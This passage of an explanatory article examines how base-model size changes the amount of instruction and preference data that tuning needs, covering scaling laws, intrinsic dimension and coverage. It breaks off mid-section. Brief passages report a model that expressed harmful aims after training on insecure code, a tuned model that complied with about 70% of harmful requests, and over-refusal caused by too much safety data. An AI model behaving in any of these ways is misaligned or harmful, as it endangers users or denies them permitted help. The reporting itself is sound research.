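# How Base Model Size Changes the Returns to Instruction and Preference Data

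## Base models, tuning data and two meanings of "fewer examples"

A large language model begins as a base model, a neural network that has learned only to predict the next piece of a text. Developers turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions by training it further on a much smaller collection of example answers and judgments about which answers are better. Good examples take skilled people a long time to write, so it matters whether a larger base model needs fewer of them, and whether each additional example helps it more or less than it would help a smaller model. People use the phrase "fewer examples" for both questions, but a larger model can need fewer examples to reach a given level of performance and still gain more from each additional one.

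### From base model to assistant

Tuning changes how a model responds to an instruction. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the same instruction to two versions of Ministral 3, a small model with three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The base version continues the instruction as if it were the start of a passage, while the tuned version answers it as a question.

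The usual recipe follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations, each pairing an instruction with an answer for the model to imitate. Training on demonstrations, called supervised fine-tuning, works much like pretraining, except that the model now learns to predict a good answer. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.

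Next the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was split into comparisons between pairs of answers, so a ranking of nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. These were used to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The model gives a probability of σ(r(A) − r(B)) that a person would prefer answer A to answer B, where σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the assistant from drifting too far from its supervised version. Some developers now skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization.

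The amounts have grown a great deal since. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists about 2.9 million demonstrations for one openly documented model. By contrast, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations. Human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

That result is the main reason the question interests people who do not have to pay for the data, because it bears on how much of an assistant's behavior was already available in the base model. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and ability from pretraining and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make a related proposal about character in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest that pretraining teaches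 a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. Researchers found the direction in a tuned model's internal activity that corresponds to its assistant character, then pushed the untuned version of the same model along it. The base model then tended to complete phrases like "My job is to" as a helpful human would. Still, a large model might need few examples because it learns new behavior quickly, and counting examples cannot distinguish that from behavior it already had.

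Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the hypothesis precise by asking how much information must be added to a model to reach a chosen score. They measured this as the length of the shortest program they could find that uses the model and reaches the score. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best result on school mathematics. After the full course of tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. So pretraining had made the performance possible, and tuning had greatly shortened the program needed to reach it, although the tuning data did include training problems for the same test. Both this measure and the number of examples a model needs are defined only for a chosen score.

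### Model size and pretraining length

A base model can be "bigger" in model size, the number of parameters, or in pretraining length, the number of tokens (word pieces) it was trained on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates pretraining compute with the standard formula, 6 × parameters × tokens. Model size and pretraining length are easy to mix up because doubling either one doubles the compute. A model with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens takes about as much compute to pretrain as one with 7 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens, so a chart that plots results against compute alone would put them at the same point on the compute axis.

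Those figures are close to a real case. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes open base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B is the same size as the larger model but was pretrained on roughly six times as many tokens. If Qwen turned out to need fewer demonstrations, size could not be the reason, but the length of pretraining or the choice of text might be.

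The word "base" has also become looser. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) reserves it for models that have been pretrained but not tuned. But many developers now add midtraining, a phase between pretraining and tuning (*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, 2025) that often includes text in the form of instructions and answers. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into a midtraining phase of 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for tuning. The Instella-MoE developers mixed demonstration-style data into pretraining. Such models were trained on many demonstrations before tuning began, so a low count of tuning examples may partly reflect where the developers set the boundary between stages.

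### Three quantities and an invented example

Suppose we tune a small and a large model on the same demonstrations, then score both out of 100 on the same test. The numbers are made up.

| Demonstrations | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 62 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 66 |

"Examples needed" means the amount of tuning data at which a model reaches a fixed score. To reach 60, the small model needs 100,000 demonstrations, and the large one needs between 1,000 and 10,000. If the large model's score rises by the same amount each time the data is multiplied by a given factor, it needs about 3,200, or roughly 30 times fewer than the small model.

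Gain per doubling is the improvement from twice as much data. Each tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings, adds 10 points for the small model and 4 for the large one, which is 3 and 1.2 points per doubling. The large model gains less from each increase but still needs far fewer examples to reach a given score, because it was already at 58 when the small model was at 40. Starting from the large model therefore minimizes the labeling cost of reaching a score of 60. For someone who already has 10,000 demonstrations, the case for buying 90,000 more is stronger with the small model.

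The saving also depends on the target score. To reach 66, the small model would need about 400,000 demonstrations and the large model 100,000, so the saving falls from a factor of 30 to a factor of 4. If both trends continued, the models would meet at 70 after a million demonstrations, and the small model would be ahead beyond that. Real curves may well bend before then (researchers often fit power laws to them). The exchange rate, which is the factor by which tuning data can shrink at equal performance when model size doubles, also depends on the target. If the large model has eight times the parameters of the small one (three doublings), the exchange rate is about 3.2 at a score of 60 and only 1.6 at 66, so a single rate means little here unless the target is stated.

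The gap between a base model and its tuned version is another quantity. Suppose the small model scored 20 before tuning and the large one scored 50. Tuning on all 100,000 demonstrations then added 40 points to the small model's score and 16 to the large one's. If the large base model had instead scored 10, because it kept writing after correct answers and the grader marked them wrong, its gap would be 56 points, even though nothing in the table would change.

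Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred their largest tuned model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few examples of good answers, the figure fell to 71%. Both comparisons used the same tuning data and model size.

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, measured the gap between base and tuned versions across 16 models, from 0.6 billion parameters to a trillion, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, tuning raised the score of a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters from 29.0% to 67.2%, and that of Kimi-K2, with a trillion, from 93.8% to 94.2%. These were finished products from different developers, and nobody varied the amount of tuning data, so the results don't establish that large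 models need little tuning. Nor can they be used to work out how many examples a model needs or how much it gains from each doubling of the data. The base and tuned models also used different sampling methods. The gap depended on the grader too. The base version of Qwen3-14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another, while Kimi-K2's small gap changed sign.

### How the choice of measure can decide the answer

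Kimi-K2 also had less room to improve in that comparison. Its base model scored 93.8%, so it could gain at most 6.2 points, while the 3-billion-parameter model gained 38. Models near a test's maximum score can show only small gains, however much tuning improves them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a test saturated when the differences among the top models fall within the noise expected from a limited number of questions. A saturated test cannot show whether more data helped. How soon a test saturates depends on its subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looked at models above and below 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard and found weaker saturation on a knowledge test than on a reasoning test.

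In the invented example, the two models' gains are closer when measured as a share of remaining errors instead of in points. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 demonstrations gains the small model 20 points and the large one 8, a ratio of 2.5, but it removes a third of the small model's errors and about a fifth of the large one's. Both measures are valid, but a study that reports only one can make the effect of model size look larger or smaller than a study that reports only the other.

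Many studies use validation loss instead of test scores. This is the error a model makes in predicting example answers that it did not train on, and in principle lower is better. Ouyang and colleagues saw validation loss start to worsen after one pass through their demonstrations, but they trained for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving. Zhou and colleagues also found that answers improved while perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, got worse.

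The mismatch persists in newer models. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on four customer tasks. In every case the loss reached its lowest point by about the second pass and then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks, while the graded quality of the answers held steady or improved through eight passes. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), a study of pretraining, suggests a likely reason. Loss depends on the absolute probability a model gives to the reference text, whereas a multiple-choice score depends only on whether the right option is more probable than the wrong ones, so the loss can rise even as the score improves.

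Loss is still useful for comparing runs of the same model. When O'Neill and colleagues held the model, task and tuning method fixed and varied only the training settings, runs with lower loss generally produced better answers. Loss was less reliable for comparing model families. Before tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks, but graders still gave them lower marks.

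Win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, can favor the less accurate model. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 general chat demonstrations from LIMA and another copy on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On a school mathematics test, the chat copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. GPT-4o, judging the same questions, preferred the chat copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. A thousand chat examples therefore seemed plenty when measured by win rate, although they had done rather little for accuracy. The two measures agreed on a second task, questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the extent of the disagreement varies with the subject.

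"Assistant behavior" covers several things that need different amounts of data. Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting mistakes had mostly levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more. General helpfulness can also level off early, at least when another model grades it. Zhou and colleagues increased the data for a 7-billion-parameter model up to 16-fold and saw no improvement on a six-point helpfulness scale.

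Refusing harmful requests is another separate target. LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations included 13 full or partial refusals. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that adding 500 or 2,000 safety examples to ordinary instruction data reduced harmful answers, but that too many made models refuse harmless requests as well. Learning to follow instructions does not by itself teach a model to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an officially released tuned model, complied with about 70% of harmful test requests.

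## Theoretical reasons why size might change the data needed

Most theories of fine-tuning predict that a larger base model needs fewer examples, but they disagree about whether it keeps improving as the data grows. If tuning mainly selects a behavior that the base model already has, a large model should stop improving early. But if small models lack the capacity to learn everything the examples teach, a large model should keep improving after they stop. Much of the mathematics concerns pretraining data or the number of parameters that tuning has to change, so applying it to model size and example counts requires extra assumptions.

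### Intrinsic dimension

Fine-tuning can adjust hundreds of millions of parameters on a few thousand labeled examples and still produce a model that works on new inputs, even though a model with that many free parameters could memorize the examples. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) argues that tuning needs far fewer degrees of freedom than the parameter count suggests.

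Their method freezes the pretrained parameters θ₀, a list of D numbers, and trains a much shorter list z of d numbers. A fixed random projection P converts the short list into a change to all D parameters:

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Every parameter can move, but only within a randomly chosen d-dimensional slice of the possible changes. Training starts at z = 0, which is the pretrained model. The researchers repeated the training with many values of d to find the smallest that reached 90% of the score from ordinary tuning. They called this value d₉₀. If ordinary tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. In a refined version, some of the d numbers set how strongly each layer changes.

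The table gives d₉₀ under the refined version for BERT and RoBERTa, two families of models that learn by filling in missing words. The large models have roughly three times as many parameters as the base models. In MRPC, a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QQP it does this for two questions.

| Model | MRPC (about 3,700 examples) | QQP (about 363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
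| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The larger model in each pair has the lower dimension, but without the layer adjustment, BERT-Large came out higher than BERT-Base on MRPC (2,493 against 1,861). Pretraining also matters, since RoBERTa-Base is much smaller than BERT-Large but has a lower dimension on both tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that dimension tended to fall with size across a wider set of existing models, but these came from different developers who used different pretraining methods. Training models of many sizes with the same recipe would have been a better experiment, but they lacked the resources to do it.

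They tested the effect of pretraining length more cleanly by retraining RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 updates and measuring d₉₀ on six datasets every 10,000 updates. The d₉₀ values fell throughout training and stayed higher for harder tasks.

The link to the number of examples is a generalization bound, which limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on its training data. With m tuning examples,

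test error ≤ training error + O(√(d/m)).

To keep the last term fixed, m has to change in proportion to d. On MRPC, RoBERTa-Large would then need about 4.3 times less data than RoBERTa-Base for the same guarantee.

The guarantee is weak. The O hides an unknown constant, and the appendix includes a factor that the main statement omits, making the term √(d log r/m), where r is the number of values each trained number can take. With 16-bit numbers and a constant of 1, the term for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC is about 0.79. This is above the 0.5 error from guessing on a two-way question, so the bound rules out nothing. On QQP, which has a hundred times more data, the term is about 0.15, which is low enough to be informative. The bound also covers only models trained inside the random slice, and Aghajanyan and colleagues had no proof that ordinary training behaves as if it were confined to one. Finally,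 d₉₀ is relative to each model's own best score, so it doesn't measure the effort needed to reach a fixed level.

Newer work has found a similar pattern in models that write answers. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on mathematics while changing very few parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model recovered about two-thirds of full training's average gain across six tests with 13 trained parameters, while the 3-billion-parameter model recovered less than a third with 16. Both models were already instruction-tuned. Qwen models also needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can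 close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully tuned one, while closing 95% takes thousands to tens of thousands.

A model that needs fewer trained parameters does not necessarily need fewer examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat small datasets and small parameter updates as two strategies for writing a short program that does a task, which makes a connection plausible. But Morris and colleagues kept the dataset fixed, so they did not test this connection. A direct test would measure both d₉₀ and the number of examples needed to reach a fixed score, using the same family of models. If d₉₀ fell as models grew but the number of examples did not change, intrinsic dimension would not explain the data requirement.

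### Selection among existing behaviors

A base model can continue a question in many ways, and tuning may only have to show it which kind of reply is wanted. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be followed by "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One demonstration may be enough to show which is wanted. In the paper's toy model, a learner starts with m equally likely rules, and a single example that fits only one of them removes all the uncertainty.

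A small Bayesian calculation shows how this could depend on the base model. Suppose the model gives prior weight w to the assistant behavior and 1 − w to a single rival, and each demonstration is k times as probable under the assistant behavior as under the rival. After n independent demonstrations the odds in favor of the assistant are

[w/(1 − w)] × kⁿ,

so reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes

n = [ln 99 + ln((1 − w)/w)] / ln k.

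If k is 4, a small model that starts at odds of one to a million needs 14 demonstrations to reach the target, and a large model that starts at one to a thousand needs 9. The large model's prior odds are a thousand times better, so it would need about five fewer demonstrations whatever the target. With less informative demonstrations, say k = 1.1, the small model needs 194 and the large model needs 121.

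A larger model could also have a higher k if it distinguishes more sharply between behaviors. Raising k from 1.1 to 1.21 halves the number of demonstrations needed, whatever the starting odds. A higher k therefore divides the number by a fixed factor, while a better prior subtracts a fixed amount from it, so only a higher k would produce a constant exchange rate between model size and data.

Comparisons select a behavior more slowly than demonstrations do. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information on average, so picking one behavior out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes about ten comparisons at best, while a single long demonstration could in principle be enough.

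Some experiments suggest that tuning examples act as evidence about a behavior. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it express harmful aims in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same answers no longer had this effect. In the calculation, the request brings k close to 1, because a well-meaning assistant would also write insecure code if asked to. Marks and colleagues leave open how this depends on model size.

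If fine-tuning only selects among behaviours the model already has, the gains should soon run out. Once the odds of the desired behaviour reach 99 to 1, another thousand examples add almost nothing, and a large model reaches that point with fewer examples. This fits the early levelling-off of formatting mistakes that Raghavendra and colleagues saw, but not the continued fall in reasoning mistakes. The examples may reduce reasoning mistakes by teaching the model something it lacks.

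Donoway and colleagues compare teaching a model a skill to collecting coupons. If the skill has 100 equally common parts and the model must see each one at least once, it needs about 519 examples on average. By the same reasoning, a larger base model that already has 90 of the parts would still need about 293, because most of the examples are spent waiting for the last few missing parts.

Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called excess description length to tell the two cases apart. It adds up the model's loss on each training example just before training on it, then subtracts the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples. The difference is how much generally useful information the model has absorbed. In teaching, the amount absorbed per example should rise for a while as the model learns to combine the parts. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure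 to several model families and sizes, reports that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance.

The evidence on size is mixed. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were enough to bring out substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved only slightly or got worse, even though their validation loss improved. Selection can explain this if w was close to zero in the smaller models.

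*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) provides moderate evidence against the simple selection account, which predicts that larger models should switch at least as quickly as smaller ones. Its experiments fine-tuned models to favor one of several random generators of synthetic text. The prior inferred from the models' behavior shifted more slowly in larger models. The evidence is only moderate because a plain logistic curve fitted the results better than the Bayesian formula did, and the inferred prior may not correspond to anything in the model.

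A sharper test would be to teach models an arbitrary rule that appears nowhere in their pretraining text. If large models learned it from as few examples as they need for ordinary helpfulness, prior weight could not explain the difference.

### Coverage of good answers

Reinforcement learning and comparisons also require the model to produce some good answers of its own. If a base model answers a problem correctly once in 100 tries, then 100 samples have a 63% chance of including a correct answer. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 1%. Training cannot reward an answer the model never produces, and a person comparing two bad answers can only pick the less bad one.

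Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise with a quantity they call the coverage profile. Let π be the source of the pretraining text and π̂ the trained model. Then

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N,

where x is a prompt and y an answer drawn from π. It is the share of the source's answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability that the source gives them, so lower is better. They apply the same definition to a source of good answers for a particular task. In that case, if the model draws about N answers and keeps the best, its success rate falls short of the source's by roughly Cov_N.

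Pretraining loss is a poor guide to coverage. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.001 and does not occur in the training data. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it probability zero, which makes the expected loss infinite even though the model is missing only 0.1% of answers. Excess loss also adds up over the length of an answer, while coverage need not worsen with length. The main theorem shows that training on next-word prediction improves coverage as the number of training sequences grows, with no explicit penalty for length. In a graph-reasoning experiment, a standard measure of excess loss improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. This may be one reason why longer pretraining can leave a model harder to tune.

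The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the source exactly. It also assumes that the text splits cleanly into prompts and answers and that the prompts are the same before and after tuning. The result matters for a task only if the pretraining text contains good answers reasonably often.

None of this directly shows that a bigger model has better coverage. The data in the theorem is pretraining data, and model size enters only through the richness of the set of models that training can choose from. A richer set makes the bound worse. For a simple model with d adjustable numbers and n training sequences, the uncovered share scales roughly as d/n. The argument for larger models depends on dropping the first assumption, because a small model may be unable to represent the source, and coverage can then depend on how close the best available model comes to it.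 Chen and colleagues did not vary model size in their main experiments.

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) examines how fine-tuning fills gaps left by pretraining, using a very simplified transformer that has to recover the hidden weights of a linear equation from examples in its prompt. Pretraining data is plentiful in some directions of the input and scarce in others, and the final test depends on both. After supervised fine-tuning, the model takes its values from the tuning data in the directions that data covers and keeps what it learned in pretraining everywhere else.

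The best demonstrations are therefore the ones the pretrained model handles poorly. In a simulation with 400 input dimensions, half of them scarce in pretraining, Javanmard and colleagues added a small amount of the well-covered half to the tuning data. As they added prompts, error fell at first and then rose, and when the interference was strong, it never returned to its lowest value. Part of the rise occurs because error is known to spike when the number of prompts approaches the number of dimensions, so the turning point in this toy model can't be used to predict the one in a real model.

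Their version of reinforcement learning scores only the final step of the model's reasoning and involves no sampling, so it only loosely approximates actual reinforcement learning. Training was stable where pretraining already covered the new task and unstable otherwise. With three reasoning steps, doubling the mismatch between the task and pretraining cuts the largest safe training step by a factor of about sixteen. In a 9.5-million-parameter transformer, more data eventually hurt supervised fine-tuning but kept helping the outcome-based training, much as the theory predicted.

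If larger base models have fewer gaps, they should need fewer demonstrations to fill them, and surplus demonstrations could harm them more. But in Javanmard and colleagues' analysis, the gaps come from the pretraining data and do not depend on model size, so it does not establish that larger models have fewer of them.

Supervised fine-tuning can overcome poor coverage, because demonstrations supply the missing answers. If a base model failed many thousands of attempts at each problem in a set and then learned to solve them from rewards alone, that would count against the theory for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage is necessary for picking the best of N samples, but say the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are still unclear. Their measure may also be too strict for reasoning tasks, since a model can reach the right answer through reasoning the source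 would rarely produce.

### Capacity

A model can store only so much in its parameters. A large and varied tuning set may use up a small model's spare capacity, so that it learns the tuning tasks at the expense of more general abilities. Google's FLAN researchers suggested this in 2021 to explain why instruction tuning made their smaller models worse at tasks outside the tuning set. A large model has enough capacity for both, so its lead over a small model should widen with each doubling of the data, which is the opposite of what selection predicts.

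The limit should matter more for demonstrations than for rewards. Morris and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning treats every word of a demonstration as equally worth learning, including accidents of phrasing, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per sampled answer. Their reinforcement learning run on school mathematics used 7,500 problems, four samples per problem and three passes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. When they allowed only 13 parameters to change, reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 76% to 91%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%.

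That experiment, however, restricted the size of the update and left the whole base model in place. *Bits That Count* does the same. It estimates how much predictive information a given number of trainable parameters can absorb, and uses this to predict when small add-on updates will do worse than full tuning. Both results show that capacity can limit learning during tuning, but they do not show whether it does so when all the parameters of a small model can change.

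Getting worse after tuning also doesn't prove that a small model ran out of capacity. In the linear model of Javanmard and colleagues, extra demonstrations do harm by overwriting what was learned in pretraining, not because there are too few parameters. The 29 worked solutions that failed to help the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model are also very unlikely to have used up its capacity.

If limited capacity is the cause, small models should fit the tuning data less well as developers add new kinds of tasks, and the harm should depend on how much distinct material there is to learn. This explanation would be less plausible if a small model fitted a large, varied tuning set as closely as a large model did but still lost ability elsewhere, or if small models kept improving at the same rate as large ones as the demonstrations became more varied.

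## Scaling laws fitted to fine-tuning results

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's loss to factors such as its size and the amount of data. The laws fitted to fine-tuning runs mostly imply that a larger base model needs far fewer examples to reach a given loss. In the better-supported fits, doubling the model's size reduces the data needed to between a fifth and an eleventh of the original amount. The laws also mostly imply that the larger model then gains less from each doubling of the data. Both findings are more consistent with the selection account than with the capacity account. However, almost all of this evidence comes from translation, summarization and computer code, which are quite unlike the open-ended requests people make of an assistant.

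### Effective data transferred

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) examines how much fine-tuning data pretraining can replace. The researchers trained models on Python code in three ways: from scratch, after pretraining on ordinary text, and after pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. Model size and dataset size each spanned four orders of magnitude, and every run continued until the loss on held-out Python stopped improving.

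"Scaling Laws for Transfer" (Hernandez et al., 2021) uses effective data transferred, or D_T, as its main quantity. When a pretrained model is fine-tuned on D_F characters of Python, D_T is the number of characters beyond D_F that a model of the same size trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, D_T was about 1,000 times D_F.

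When tuning data was scarce, D_T followed a simple formula:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. "Scarce" means at most a tenth of the data a model would need to get within about 1% of its best possible performance. For models pretrained on text, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Making a model ten times larger therefore multiplies the effective data by 10^0.38, or 2.4, and tuning on 100 times as much Python multiplies it by nearly as much (100^0.18, or 2.3). This is why Hernandez and colleagues claim that ten times the size is worth about 100 times the tuning data.

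The trade holds effective data, D_T, fixed and lets the loss vary. D_T compares a pretrained model with an untrained one of the same size. Two models of different sizes with equal D_T therefore each match a different baseline, and the larger baseline will often have the lower loss.

With the other pretraining mix, which included code, β stayed at 0.38 but α fell to 0.096. By the same arithmetic, making the model ten times larger is then equivalent to using about 9,000 times as much tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a small α as a sign that the pretraining and tuning data are alike. In that case, extra Python adds little to effective data, so matching the gain from a larger model takes far more of it.

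The trade between model size and fine-tuning data holds for loss only when data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on little Python soon stopped benefiting from size, because data had become the only limit. In this range, equal effective data means roughly equal loss at any model size, so the text-to-Python exponents imply that doubling model size lowers loss about as much as multiplying the fine-tuning data by 2^(0.38/0.18), or about 4.3. The pretrained models kept improving with size on the same small datasets, which is more direct evidence that larger base models make better use of limited tuning data.

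To predict the loss itself, Hernandez and colleagues proposed putting D_T into an older law for models trained from scratch:

L ≈ [(N_C/N)^a + D_C/D_T]^b

N_C, D_C, a and b are constants. The first term in the brackets is the limit set by model size, and the second is the limit set by data. Under this formula, a very small model gains little from more tuning data because its size limits it, so the gain per doubling of data can rise with model size before it falls. The formula is therefore compatible with the capacity account. But the older law fitted their from-scratch Python runs too poorly for them to build on it, so the combined formula remains a suggestion.

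Pretraining could also hurt performance. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models of around a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first. The small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have brought them close to their best performance. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, suggesting that pretraining had set the weights in a way that later training could not easily undo. The formula for D_T cannot represent this harm because its value is never negative. The researchers did not check whether better training settings would have fixed the problem, and they thought large models might well behave differently.

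They also used settings chosen for training on text from scratch, and their runs on the smallest datasets ended before the learning rate had finished warming up. They measured only one target, Python, and did not know whether the law would apply to supervised or reinforcement learning, though they had preference data in mind as a use for it. They suggested that anyone deciding whether to buy more of an expensive dataset first tune on 1% and 10% of the existing data, then tune models of several sizes on all of it, and compare the losses.

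### Exchange rates from a joint law

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted the loss directly, which makes it possible to work out exchange rates at a fixed loss. At Google they pretrained two series of bilingual models, one for English and German and one for English and Chinese, at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters. They then tuned them on translation between those languages or on summarizing news articles, using as many as 25 million examples. Their law is

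L = A/(X^α · D^β) + E

where D is the number of tuning examples and X is either model size or the amount of pretraining data, each with its own A and α. (The letters are the other way round from Hernandez and colleagues: here β belongs to the tuning data.) E is the loss that no amount of data removes, and the rest is reducible loss.

Two models have the same loss under this law when X^α · D^β is the same for both. If the second has twice the X of the first, then

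D₁/D₂ = 2^(α/β)

so the larger model can manage with that many times fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues do not report exchange rates, and the last two columns below are arithmetic on their fitted exponents. "Full" means that tuning could change every parameter. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the model and trains a small add-on to its weights.

| Task and method | α, model size | α, pretraining data | β, tuning data | Data saved per doubling of size | Data saved per doubling of pretraining |
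|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, full | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 11× | 2.6× |
| English–Chinese, full | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 5.4× | 2.3× |
| Summarization, full | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 6.8× | 2.4× |
| English–German, LoRA | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.081 | 22× | 4.7× |
| English–Chinese, LoRA | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.025 | 5,400× | 150× |
| Summarization, LoRA | 0.11 | 0.073 | 0.03 | 13× | 5.4× |

The figure of 5,400 is too unreliable to take seriously. With β at 0.025, doubling the tuning data removes less than 2% of the reducible loss, so matching any benefit from model size takes an enormous amount of data. Dividing by such a small number also magnifies small errors, and rounding in the two printed exponents alone allows anything from about 4,000 to 7,400. Prompt tuning, which trains only a string of artificial words placed before the input, has a β of 0.015 on the same task and an exchange rate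 of more than four million. The law was also least accurate in these two settings when predicting the 16-billion-parameter model, which Zhang and colleagues had kept out of the fit. They attribute this partly to having only four sizes to fit and partly to trouble in pretraining the largest English–Chinese model.

The rates for full tuning are more believable, but only for one doubling of model size at a time. On English–German translation, the tuning sets ranged from 100,000 to 4.5 million examples, a factor of 45. One doubling is worth 11 times the data, which fits inside that range. Two doublings are worth 122 times the data, so the law predicts that a 1-billion-parameter model would match a 4-billion-parameter one only outside the tested range. The LoRA runs used between 8,000 and 100,000 examples, a factor of 12.5, and all three LoRA rates exceed that factor. The fits therefore imply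 that no model in the LoRA experiments caught up with one twice its size.

The highest full-tuning rate, 11 for English–German, also comes from the one setting where a saving at equal loss may mean little for translation quality. In most settings, Zhang and colleagues found that lower loss correlated closely with better scores on an automatic measure of translation or summary quality. With full tuning on English–German across model sizes, the correlation was only −0.18.

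Model size had the larger exponent in every row, so a given increase in pretraining compute seems to save more tuning data when it goes into a larger model than when it goes into longer pretraining. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about performance, though they noted that broad pretraining data might matter more for creative tasks. The comparison is flawed because they could not afford to pretrain separate models on different amounts of data, so they used snapshots of one 1-billion-parameter model taken partway through its training. A snapshot is not the same as a model whose training schedule was designed to end at that point, and they acknowledged that using snapshots was less than ideal.

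### Multiplicative and additive laws

Zhang and colleagues' law is multiplicative, so increasing either model size or tuning data shrinks the same reducible loss. Each doubling of the data removes a fixed fraction of that loss, about 10% on English–German with full tuning. A larger model starts with less reducible loss, so the same fraction is a smaller amount. According to the fit, going from one million examples to two million lowers the loss by about 0.031 for the 1-billion-parameter model and about 0.011 for the 8-billion-parameter model. As in the invented example at the start, the larger model needs fewer examples and gains less from each doubling, but here the exchange rate between model size and data is the same at every target loss. This matches the case in the Bayesian calculation where each example gives a larger model more evidence.

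The main alternative is an additive law, in which size and data reduce separate parts of the loss:

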